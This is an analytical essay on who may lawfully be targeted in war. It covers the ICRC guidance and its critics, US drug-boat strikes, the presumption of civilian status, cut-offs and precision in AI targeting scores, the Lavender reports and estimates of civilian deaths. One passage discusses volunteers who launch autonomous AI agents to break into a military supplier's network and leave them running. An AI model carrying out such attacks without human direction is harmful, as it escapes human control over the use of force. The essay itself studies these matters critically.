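Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal branch, objected that the guidance favours armed groups over armies, because an enemy may attack an army's cook at any time but must treat an insurgent cook as a civilian. He would count support staff on both sides as members of their forces. Melzer answers that an army's cooks are combatants who have a right to fight and are often trained to do so, whereas insurgents' cooks resemble the civilian contractors armies hire.

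Watkin's argument is strong when a group arms and trains its cooks and can order them to the front, but a local woman whom the group pays to make bread has far more in common with a contractor. A rule that treats all cooks the same will misclassify some of them.

Schmitt accepted the three tests but wanted looser versions. He would count acts that strengthen one's own side as well as acts that hurt the enemy, and he thought "one causal step" was far too strict, especially for people who make improvised bombs. Melzer replied that nearly everyone in a country at war strengthens their own side in some way. This seems a good answer to Schmitt's first proposal but a weaker defence of the one-step rule, which treats a bomb-maker differently from the person who plants the bomb even when they work together every week.

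William Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, criticized the "revolving door", by which a civilian loses protection during each attack and regains it in between. Suppose a man acting alone plants a roadside bomb every Thursday. Under the guidance, soldiers may shoot him on Thursdays but must try to arrest him on other days unless he threatens somebody. Boothby would let them treat him as a target until he gave up for good. Melzer thinks the revolving door is how the law is supposed to work, because soldiers who see the man on a Sunday can seldom be sure what he did before or will do next. The dispute covers fewer people than it first appears to, because a man who plants bombs every week for an armed group has a continuous combat function and does not regain protection between attacks.

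Hays Parks, a former Pentagon adviser on the law of war, rejected the guidance's final limit, which bars attackers from using more force than they need, even against a lawful target. He denied that the law of war ever obliges soldiers to capture an enemy when they could kill him. The experts at the ICRC's meetings had also disagreed about this. They agreed that soldiers need not run extra risks to spare an enemy fighter, and nobody claimed that soldiers may kill one when there is plainly no military need.

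### Six people under three readings

The table applies the three readings to people living in territory that an armed group governs, and to a volunteer hacker. Some verdicts appear in the texts, and others follow from the texts' reasoning.

| Person | ICRC guidance | US manual | Israeli judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer who investigates thefts | Protected | Unclear; depends on links to the armed wing | Protected |
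| Paymaster who hands out fighters' wages | Protected | Probably a target at any time | Probably protected |
| Cook who lives with the fighters | Protected | Probably a target at any time | Probably protected |
| Bomb-maker in a workshop | Protected, unless the bomb is for a specific operation | Target at any time | Probably a target |
| Farmer who fights at night | Target at any time if fighting is his regular role in the group; otherwise only during each operation | Target at any time if he is a member or fights repeatedly | Target between attacks too if the group is his "home"; otherwise only during each attack |
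| Civilian who uses AI to attack a military network | Target during the attack; disputed if he launches an autonomous system and leaves | Target during the attack, and between attacks if there is a pattern | Probably a target during the attack |

The three readings differ most over the paymaster, the cook and the bomb-maker, whose jobs are easy to describe and whose files could be complete. Under all three, the farmer's case depends on how often he fights and for whom, which is usually much harder to find out.

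The status of police officers has already been disputed. Israel attacked police stations in Gaza on the first day of its 2008–09 war with Hamas and argued that the police were part of Hamas's armed forces. A UN inquiry led by Judge Richard Goldstone concluded that the force was civilian, though some officers may also have belonged to armed groups. Under the ICRC's reasoning, keeping order lacks the belligerent link, but a police unit loses its civilian status if an armed group merges it into its fighting forces. The American list of indicators contains no warning that some armed groups have separate political or social wings, so an officer who carries a gun and obeys the group's orders could easily match the indicators.

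Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026) consider three versions of the hacker case in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, with groups such as the IT Army of Ukraine in mind. That group's Telegram channel attracted about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022. In the first version, a volunteer asks a language model to help write an attack program and runs it himself. In the second, a volunteer approves each step that an AI agent proposes. Both volunteers take a direct part in hostilities if the target is military. In the third, a volunteer tells a team of AI agents to break into the network of a Russian military supplier, starts them and walks away. Over hours or days, the agents find weaknesses, write the code and choose when to strike.

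Saito and colleagues argue that the guidance misclassifies the volunteer who walks away. It puts him in the same class as financiers and weapons researchers, because many steps separate his act from the harm and no other human is carrying out an operation that his act could be part of. They consider this result contrary to the purpose of the rule.

Their conclusion about causation is doubtful. Melzer counts loading bombs for an attack as direct participation even if the crew will choose the target only in flight, so a person can participate directly without settling the details in advance. The example is not decisive, because the crew who choose the target are human. Starting the agents also seems much closer to firing a weapon than to paying for one.

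A bigger problem is deciding when the volunteer's participation ends. If it ends when he closes his laptop, he regains protection while his agents are still attacking. If it lasts as long as they run, the enemy may kill him at dinner two days later, although his death might not stop the agents. The guidance implies that someone who lays a mine stops participating once he has returned from laying it, even though the mine stays armed. The shorter period would also suit the volunteer, unless he keeps giving the agents instructions.

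Many volunteer cyberattacks would not qualify as direct participation in hostilities. The IT Army's targets have included banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services. Disrupting these would fall below the threshold of harm unless it affected the military, hurt someone or destroyed something.

### The strikes on suspected drug boats

Since September 2025, American forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that they suspected of carrying drugs. Everyone agrees that there is a war in the cases above, but critics deny that the law of war applies to these attacks at all. A strike that killed six people on 30 November 2026 was the 73rd that the military had disclosed, and the campaign had by then killed at least 246 people, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). US Southern Command, which runs operations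 in the region, called the six dead "narco-terrorists" but did not give their names or nationalities.

The Trump administration told Congress that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. It describes the cartels as armed groups, their trafficking as an armed attack on the country and the smugglers as "unlawful combatants". If that is right, the military may kill smugglers on sight, as it may kill enemy soldiers. The Justice Department has also made a different argument, in a memorandum released in January 2026 on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It wrote that the law of war permits the death of civilians who take a direct part in hostilities "such as by assisting in war-sustaining activities". The first argument makes smugglers targets because they belong to a cartel, while the second would treat them as civilians who may be attacked because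 of what they do.

Critics reject both. An armed conflict with a group requires an organised armed group and sustained fighting between it and the state, and selling drugs is a crime but does not count as fighting. Melzer's guidance treats organised violence below that level, including violence by pirates and gangsters, as a matter for law enforcement. Police may generally use lethal force only against an imminent threat to life. In an article on the strikes, Just Security found no legal basis for targeting the boats, the drugs or the people on board, even under the law of war.

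The memorandum's phrase "war-sustaining" comes from an American doctrine about objects. The United States claims the right to destroy objects that earn money for an enemy's war, such as the oil Islamic State sold, but most states reject that claim. Just Security's article on the memorandum points out that American forces never extended the doctrine to people. Before bombing Islamic State's oil tankers, they dropped leaflets urging the drivers to leave, because they considered the drivers civilians. So even if there were a war with the cartels and the boats were lawful targets, the crews would be civilians, and the rule of proportionality would apply to their expected deaths.

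Based on what is public, the critics have a much stronger case than the administration. The administration's best argument is that cartels are heavily armed and that their drugs kill large numbers of Americans. But those deaths happen through a long chain of dealers and buyers, and a smuggler is trying to make a sale rather than help one side defeat another. The administration had not released its legal opinion on the boats when it published the one on Venezuela, and the American Civil Liberties Union is seeking the boat opinion under freedom of information law (ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*).

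The ACLU describes the people killed on the boats as civilians, as most people would. Strictly, though, the term applies only in an armed conflict. If there is none, the crews are people whom the state may not kill without an immediate need to save life. A targeting system whose only labels are "combatant" and "civilian" therefore assumes, as the government claims, that there is an armed conflict. Even if the system recognised smugglers' speedboats perfectly, that would not settle whether the assumption is correct.

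### What a written rule can capture

A written rule can fix the order of the questions that determine whether a person may be attacked. Huston (2018) begins by treating everyone as protected, then asks whether a person is a member of the armed forces, then whether he belongs to an organised armed group, and finally whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities. The boat strikes suggest that a rule for software should start with an earlier question, whether an armed conflict exists and with whom. A government's lawyers would have to answer that question before anyone used the system.

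Some of the answers are also easy to write down. Membership of a regular army depends on enlistment and discharge. Medical staff and chaplains are exempt from attack. An institution can decide in advance whether to follow the ICRC or the Pentagon on paymasters, and the software can then treat every paymaster the same way.

Deciding who may be attacked requires judgement about what people do and why. The "continuous combat function" rule is short, but applying it takes evidence of someone's regular work, which phone contacts and movements seldom provide. Whether a bomb in a workshop is general stock or part of a specific attack depends on a plan that the analyst may never see. The American indicators are easier to observe, but the manual gives them no fixed weights, and commanders must assess them in context. A developer who turns them into a score has to choose the weights, and so decides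 much of the definition. Weights that worked against al-Qaeda may fail badly when applied to a group that runs schools and courts.

Leaving a group is even harder to record than joining one. Under the ICRC's test, a fighter can regain protection by moving away for a long time and returning to civilian life, without telling anyone. Under the American manual, former members should show clearly that they have left, for instance by swearing loyalty to the government, which could get them killed if the group still controls their village. The passage of time counts only alongside other evidence. A file that reads "member, 2022" can therefore keep a man on a target list for years after he has gone back to farming, much as the old entry kept the school at Minab on one. Software could at least show the date of the last evidence that he fought and require an analyst to review his file before anyone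 relies on it.

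## Doubt, scores and cut-offs

An army can define exactly who counts as a fighter and still not know whether a particular man is one. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) gives the example of a man carrying a rifle towards an insurgent camp, who may belong to the group or may be armed because the district is full of robbers. Another example is a person digging a hole by a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. The law has a default rule for such cases. Software turns the doubt into a score, and someone then has to set the cut-off.

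### The presumption of civilian status

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. Under Melzer's guidance for the Red Cross, soldiers must also presume that a civilian is protected unless they have good grounds to think he is taking a direct part in hostilities.

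Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost every attack on a person without a uniform, because some doubt nearly always remains. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have long attacked despite some doubt. They find that neither the protocol nor the Red Cross commentary on it specifies precisely how much doubt rules out an attack, and they offer no number themselves. They think the certainty an attacker needs depends on the situation and cannot be a fixed threshold.

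Governments, courts and the ICRC have worded the standard differently. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after commanders have assessed their information. In the *Galić* case in 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the person was a combatant. Under the ICRC guidance, attackers should base the decision on information that they can obtain in practice and can reasonably regard as reliable. Britain's wording seems the most permissive, because an officer with moderate doubts may still attack.

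### "Near certainty" and "reasonable certainty"

American forces use phrases to express degrees of certainty. Their rules of engagement have defined "positive identification" as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. President Obama's 2013 guidance for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required near certainty both that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. The Somali case showed that a later government could relax the rules by replacing "near certainty" with "reasonable certainty".

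Neither phrase has a numerical definition. If one officer takes "near certainty" to mean 99 per cent and another takes it to mean 90, the first should expect 1 mistake in every 100 strikes and the second should expect 10, but both can report that they met the standard.

The phrases also cover separate questions. An officer may be sure that the man in a car is the man on a list without knowing whether the man on the list is a fighter. If staff are 90 per cent sure of each point, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, they are only 81 per cent sure that the man they are about to attack is both the listed man and a fighter. Certainty about bystanders also depends on the definition of a civilian. A commander who counts an armed group's cooks as members can be nearly certain that a building contains no civilians even if six cooks are asleep in it.

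### The American manual since 2023

The Pentagon used to deny that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It did so in its 2015 Law of War Manual, after quoting the protocol's rules on doubt, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), one of a series of posts by military lawyers and scholars. The manual's drafters feared that armed groups could exploit a presumption by hiding among civilians, which would put civilians in more danger.

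Since July 2023, the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The new text, quoted in another Articles of War post, describes this presumption as the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgement. The revision also added a section on feasible ways to verify a target. When the Department of Defense announced the revision, it stressed that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance".

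Military lawyers disagreed about the change. Michael Meier, writing in the Articles of War series, thought the presumption already reflected American practice. A critic in the same series objected that targeting almost always involves doubt, so a legal adviser would have to tell commanders to presume that a target is a civilian without being able to say how much certainty would overcome the presumption. Every practitioner the critic had spoken to disliked the revision. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, considered it a significant change in the Pentagon's view of the law but confusing to implement.

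The critic is right that there is no standard for how much commanders must know before they attack, but the old manual didn't set one either. Commanders already had to judge that for themselves. Under the presumption, they have a rule to follow when they don't know enough.

The 2023 text still appears to be in force. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) cites it as the current version, and there seems to be no public report of a withdrawal since. But the Pentagon has cut many of the people who would help commanders apply it. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Hegseth abolished the department's civilian-protection programme against the advice of senior officers, though he may have to restore part of it. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection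 Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. A commander can overcome the presumption with whatever information the staff provide, so it protects few people if nobody looks for signs that a target is a civilian.

### Why a score is not a legal finding

Wolf separates the legal decision that a class of people may be attacked from the choice of features used to recognise them. An attacker may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces. His uniform is only a proxy for that membership, but in most wars between states it is reliable enough that the difference hardly matters. When armed groups don't wear uniforms, the available proxies, such as frequent changes of phone, are much weaker, and software has to combine many of them.

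In Wolf's invented example, a system looks for ten features. Someone who shows all ten has a 90 per cent probability of being a target. With nine, the figure falls to 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which feature is missing, and with eight it might be 70. A single feature that counts against membership, such as being a woman in a group with no female fighters, could cut the probability to 0.1 per cent.

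Suppose such a system gives the cook from the hypothetical compound a rating of 83 out of 100. The rating can be read as a probability of 83 per cent only if someone has checked that about 83 in 100 people with that rating belong to the category. Even then, it is the probability that he belongs to the category as the analysts applied it when they labelled the training files. If they labelled clerks and cooks "fighter", the system may correctly predict that label for the cook even though he may be a civilian in law.

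A legal finding also concerns a person at a particular moment. A fighter who has surrendered, or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, is no longer a lawful target, even though his phone records have not changed. Articles of War's *Military Use of Biometrics Series*, a post by the legal scholar Emelie Andersin, makes this point about facial recognition, which can identify a man without establishing what protection he has. Andersin adds that a high score can lead a commander to give too little weight to later evidence against it.

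Scores can still be useful. A soldier's impression of a stranger is also a guess based on proxies, and an army can measure a program's error rate more easily than a frightened soldier's. But a score is only evidence, and the rule of precautions still requires attackers to verify the target.

### What a cut-off does

An invented territory has 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A system there catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

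- fighters flagged: 0.90 × 30,000 = 27,000
- others flagged: 0.01 × 970,000 = 9,700
- total flagged: 36,700, of whom 27,000, or 74 per cent, are fighters

A system's precision is the share of flagged people who really belong to the category. A developer could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 1 per cent even though 26 per cent of the people flagged are not fighters. The two percentages differ because the first is a share of all non-fighters and the second a share of the people flagged. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for both. This is easy to do and could badly mislead a commander.

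Precision also depends on how common fighters are (the base rate). If the territory had only 3,000 fighters, the same system would flag 2,700 of them and 9,970 other people, and its precision would fall to 21 per cent. An army that tested its software in an armed group's stronghold and then used it in a quiet province would see precision fall in this way even if the code stayed the same.

Staff can raise or lower the cut-off. The middle row below is the system just described, and the other two rows are invented to show what typically happens when they do.

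| Cut-off | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision | Fighters among the people added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,000 | 970 | 95% | – |
| Middle | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% | 51% |
| Low | 29,100 | 38,800 | 43% | 7% |

The last column matters most to someone considering a lower cut-off. Moving from the middle cut-off to the low one adds 31,200 people to the list, of whom only 2,100 are fighters. The average for the whole list makes this hard to see because the easy cases at the top raise it.

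Wolf describes the same dilemma with different numbers. If staff flag only people who show every feature, 99 per cent of those flagged may be targets, but the system might miss half of all real targets. If staff accept people who show nine-tenths of the features, the system finds more of the targets it missed but also flags more civilians.

### Widening the label

If 5,000 of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged at the middle cut-off are police officers, and the army then decides that police officers count as fighters, the system has flagged 32,000 people correctly by the new definition. Its measured precision rises from 74 to 87 per cent. The reported error rate halves, although the list contains the same 36,700 names and the officers are no more dangerous than before.

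If the territory has 12,000 police officers, counting them brings the number of "fighters" to 42,000, and a fuller test would show that the system catches 76 per cent of that total instead of 90. But staff who check only the people on the list will never discover this, because the officers the system missed are not on it.

So far only the scoring of the results has changed. If developers also retrain the software with police officers labelled as fighters, it will list more police officers and more people who live and communicate like them, such as ambulance crews and council staff.

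### Weighing two mistakes

Decision theory offers a way to choose a cut-off. Let p be the probability that a person is a fighter, W the cost of attacking someone who isn't one, and M the cost of leaving a fighter alone. The expected cost of attacking is (1 − p) × W, and the expected cost of holding fire is p × M. Attacking costs less when

(1 − p) × W < p × M, which is the same as p > W / (W + M)

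If a wrongful attack and a missed fighter are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a wrongful attack is four times as bad, the cut-off is 0.8, the figure used in the example of the hypothetical compound. For a cut-off of 0.99, a wrongful attack has to be 99 times as bad as a missed fighter.

The formula can also be used backwards to show what a given cut-off assumes. About half of the people added between the high and middle cut-offs in the table are fighters, so attacking them makes sense only if killing someone who isn't a fighter is about as bad as missing a fighter. For the people added between the middle and low cut-offs, missing a fighter would have to be nearly 14 times as bad as a wrongful attack. An officer who lowers the cut-off that far accepts this ratio in practice, though few would defend it openly.

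The calculation assumes that staff can only attack or hold fire, but they can often watch for longer, ask another source or try to make an arrest. If W is 4, M is 1 and p is 0.8, a check that always gave the right answer would save 0.8 units on average. At p = 0.98 it would save only 0.08, because it would rarely change the decision. An army with few analysts should therefore have them first check the people whose scores are close to the cut-off.

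Wolf interprets the legal duty to verify similarly, holding that a precaution is feasible, and so required, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage. Suppose a list of 1,000 people wrongly includes some civilians, and a slower calculation would halve that number. If the list includes 200 civilians, the slower calculation would remove 100, and the delay is probably worthwhile. If it includes only 10, the calculation would remove 5, and an army might have a case for refusing. This comparison requires knowing the error rate, so Wolf treats measuring it as a precaution too.

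### Is choosing a cut-off a value judgement?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot keep values out of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. The strength needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner wanted far better evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

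For targeting, the argument implies that W and M are not facts about the enemy. Better sensors and more training data can improve the estimate of p, but they cannot show whether a wrongful attack is four times or 40 times as bad as a missed fighter.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A software company could likewise say that its system outputs a probability of 0.83 and the commander chooses the cut-off. Rudner had anticipated this reply. On his argument, a scientist who reports a probability of 0.83 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.83, and has decided that the evidence for it is good enough.

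Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found that scientists make such decisions much earlier in their research. In one of her examples, experts looked at the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which contained tumours. A pathologist who calls more of the borderline slides tumours will miss fewer hazards but raise more false alarms. Analysts who label old intelligence files have the same choice. If they mark each doubtful file "fighter", everyone who resembles the people in those files gets a higher score, and the commander who later sets the cut-off cannot see that this happened.

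Douglas's examples show that the software company cannot hand over all of the value judgement, but Jeffrey's division of labour may still be useful. Where analysts have labelled carefully and recorded their doubtful cases, the commander's choice of cut-off may matter far more than the analysts' choices did, and it is better for a commander than a programmer to set the cut-off.

Lawyers can object that this exercise rests on a misunderstanding of the law, which sets no numerical threshold. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would conclude in the circumstances, and those vary too much for a formula. Schmitt and Schauss express their own ideas as formulae but warn that using them as mechanical calculations would badly distort their intent. The law also forbids an attack on a known civilian however useful it might be, while the formula lets the attack's benefits outweigh his death.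 On this view, the cut-off only sorts what an analyst reads, and the legal judgement comes later.

The objection is a good reason not to present 0.8 as the legal standard. But software that produces a list has a cut-off even if the law doesn't specify one, in which case whoever sets it must choose it on other grounds. The list can fairly be called reading material only if people then read the files. If they approve each name within seconds, the cut-off determines who will be attacked.

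The lack of a set number does not make every cut-off lawful. Wolf thinks that using a system with an extremely high error rate could amount to an indiscriminate attack if human reviewers did not correct the errors. A cut-off below 0.5 is also hard to reconcile with the presumption of civilian status if the list leads straight to attacks, since the army would be attacking people who were more likely than not to be civilians. The ban on trading civilian lives for advantage applies to people the attacker knows or must presume to be civilians. Any army that attacks under uncertainty will kill some people by mistake, and the formula only requires it to state how many such deaths it is prepared to accept.

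### The reports about Lavender

The most detailed public account of a cut-off in use concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. It comes from +972 Magazine's investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. All had served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023 and had worked with AI in targeting.

According to these officers, Lavender draws on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The army trained it on information about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender looks for similar patterns in everyone else and rates almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as possible targets.

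At first, the army used Lavender's lists only as an aid. About two weeks into the fighting, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was correct for 90 per cent of them. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The officers said that for suspected junior militants, the only remaining check was that the target was male. One officer, "B.", spent about 20 seconds on each target.

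If the 10 per cent error rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Sampling error is a minor concern, since a sample of 400 people would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. It is much less clear what the staff counted as a correct answer. Abraham first describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas" and later writes that the 10 per cent counted as errors were not in its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police, clerks and rescue workers. If the staff accepted any affiliation as correct, the share who were lawful targets could have been well below 90 per cent.

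The 90 per cent figure also applies only to the cut-off in use when the staff drew the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept demanding more. As the invented table showed, the people added by a lower cut-off are much less likely to be fighters than those already on the list. Under the formula, a shortage of targets justifies lowering the cut-off only if missing each remaining fighter has become worse or a wrongful attack less bad.

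B. said the total also kept changing because the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly at some times than at others. Under a broader definition, the system selected civil defence workers and police officers, who in B.'s view helped the Hamas government but hardly endangered soldiers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence workers, in the training data. He was less worried about those workers than about civilians whose communications resembled theirs, because the system would now tend to select them too.

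Civil defence workers rescue people and fight fires, and the protocol, which Israel has not joined, gives them special protection. Under the ICRC's function test, they would be civilians unless they also fought. One of Abraham's sources asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, is an operative. He called it "a vague boundary". An accuracy test cannot settle this question, because testers must decide who counts as an operative before they can mark the results.

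Other mistakes were errors of fact. The system flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. said the most common error occurred when a target gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Checking the target's sex cannot catch these mistakes when the other person is also male. In the invented territory, if one in ten of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged were women, the check would raise precision only from 74 to 76 per cent.

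B. partly defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument when the alternative is an angry soldier deciding alone. It is weaker as a defence of what the officers described, because they could have used the software to narrow the search and had analysts examine each person it found.

### The Israeli military's denial

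The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 that it kept no such kill list, that it did not use AI to incriminate people, and that an analyst had to examine each target independently. In a longer statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says it is "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to break international law.

The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed organisations in Gaza. It denies that the database is a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack, and its procedures forbid staff to rely solely on a person's presence in it. A trained analyst must identify each target under a binding directive that limits human targets to members of an organised armed group and people taking a direct part in hostilities. An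 authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's work. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the civilian harm expected from that attack.

Some of this is compatible with the officers' account. The IDF describes its procedures, which people under pressure often break, and the officers describe what they did during a few weeks of 2023. But the two accounts conflict on whether the army authorised the shortcut, as the officers said it did. If they are right, the fault lay with the people who gave the order, and better compliance by junior staff would not have prevented the shortcut.

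Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that analysts use it to find suspected militants. The claim that a cut-off is used also has some support that does not depend on anonymous sources. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the data science centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit said of a similar targeting tool, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the final decisions.

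The rest is unconfirmed. Only Abraham's sources support the figure of 37,000, the sample that showed 90 per cent accuracy, the contents of the training data and the lowering of the cut-off. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the people Lavender marked were attacked, or how many of those were civilians. The sources also differ on how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it took place only in the first week or two. But approval to adopt Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another source described tens of thousands of names entering a tracking system some weeks later. Wolf, who uses Lavender as an illustration, calls the facts debated and does not assume that the army used it as reported.

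The IDF could answer some of these questions without naming informants, for instance by publishing the results of its accuracy checks and the definition its analysts applied. In its statement, the IDF gives Hamas's military wing as an example of an armed group whose members it may attack. It has not explained how an analyst decides whether a police officer or a civil defence worker belongs to that wing.

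## Estimating the civilian share of the dead

The civilian share is the proportion of those killed who were civilians. Officials often give a ratio of civilians to fighters instead, and the two are easy to confuse. Two civilians per fighter is a share of 67 per cent, and one per fighter is 50 per cent. In January 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war* reported more than three civilians per fighter, based on 71,667 deaths and an Israeli claim of at least 22,000 dead fighters. Those figures give more than three deaths per fighter, but about 2.3 civilians per fighter.

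### Three methods and what they assume

Few wars have a record of who among the dead was fighting. Gaza's health ministry publishes the names, ages and sexes of those killed, but doesn't separate fighters from civilians. Researchers and armies estimate the civilian share in three main ways.

Analysts can estimate the civilian share of the dead by counting only women, children and older people as civilians. This assumes that none of them fought, and it gives a minimum because some of the other men killed were civilians too.

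Analysts can estimate civilian deaths by subtracting the fighters they have identified by name from all deaths. This assumes that the list of dead fighters is complete, that everyone on it was a fighter, and that the total is complete. Any dead fighter who was not identified is counted as a civilian.

Another method is to count every man of fighting age as a fighter unless someone shows otherwise. For a whole population, this gives the same number of civilian deaths as counting only women, children and older people, but it presents that minimum as the actual number.

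Suppose a bomb kills 20 people: eight women and children, and 12 men, five of whom are fighters. The army can name three of the five. The true civilian share is 75 per cent. Counting only the women and children as civilians, which treats all the men as fighters, gives 40 per cent. Counting everyone except the three named fighters as civilians gives 85 per cent.

### "Military-age males" in the Obama years

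Becker and Shane (2012) reported in *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* that President Obama had accepted a CIA method for counting the dead in drone strikes. Several administration officials said the method in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. In 2011, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had said that a year of strikes had killed no non-combatants. Three former senior intelligence officials told the reporters they did not believe such low numbers, and another official complained that the people counting the corpses were "not really sure who they are."

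Officials defended the method as simple logic, arguing that al-Qaeda was too paranoid to let innocent neighbours ride along with its men. A man in a truck full of guns is indeed more likely to be a fighter than a man in a market. But if 80 per cent of such men are fighters, counting all of them as fighters misclassifies 200 civilians for every 1,000 men killed. Correcting the count requires evidence from remote places where the CIA had little reason to look for it.

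The White House declined to comment on the record to ProPublica. An anonymous official said the report was "not wrong" to say that the government assumed all fighting-age men were involved if they were in a house where it knew people were making explosives or planning an attack. That covers less than a whole strike zone. It remained unclear whether the practice was new and whether it applied outside the CIA. The age range was also vague. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, military doctrine does not define "military-age male", and in parts of Afghanistan the similar term "fighting-age males" covered anyone from 15 to 70.

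In May 2013 the White House's *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force* said in a footnote that the government did not deem all military-aged males near a target to be combatants. The footnote did not explain how to count men about whom nothing was known. ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, addressed such cases in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). Its upper figure for non-combatants included people whom analysts had too little evidence to call combatants, the reverse of the reported CIA practice.

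ODNI still reported a very small civilian share. For 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015, it gave 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths and 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths, which put non-combatants at 2 to 5 per cent of the dead. It acknowledged that outside organisations had counted from just over 200 to just over 900 non-combatant deaths. If ODNI's total for all deaths was about right, 900 would be roughly a third of it.

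ODNI explained this by saying that it had secret intelligence and that militants planted false stories in the local press. Like the Pentagon's manual, it also judged membership partly by whether someone did a soldier's kind of work. A test this broad leaves few people's status in doubt, so presuming that people of unknown status are civilians changes little. Common Dreams (2016) pointed out that the summary did not make clear whether "non-combatant" meant the same as "civilian" in law. A 2016 executive order required such figures every year, but the Trump administration revoked the requirement in March 2019, according to Gigafact (2020).

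Presuming that unidentified dead men were fighters can also make software seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a program forecasts no civilian deaths, and the strike kills ten men, of whom only four can be identified as fighters. If staff record the other six as fighters too, the forecast will appear correct.

### The leaked Israeli database

In August 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, used the subtraction method. The reporters had obtained figures, though not names, from a classified database that Israeli military intelligence keeps. It lists 47,653 people whom the army considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 it recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and another 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. The health ministry's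 toll was then about 53,000:

(53,000 − 8,900) / 53,000 = 83 per cent

With only the certain deaths, the share rises to 86 per cent.

The magazine's intelligence sources said the database misses some fighters. It leaves out members whose bodies nobody could identify and Gazans who fought without belonging to either group. (It also leaves out Hamas mayors and ministers, whom Israel treats as targets, but most of them would legally be civilians.) If the total of 53,000 is right, the "at least" in the headline is wrong, because counting the missing fighters would lower the civilian share.

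Unrecorded deaths can raise the civilian share. If the ministry was still missing 35 per cent of violent deaths in May, as the Gaza Mortality Survey found for January, the true total was about 81,000. The share would then stay at 83 per cent even if the database had missed 4,700 dead fighters. The list may also include people, such as the military wing's clerks, who are not fighters under the Red Cross's function test. The true civilian share could therefore be higher or lower than 83 per cent.

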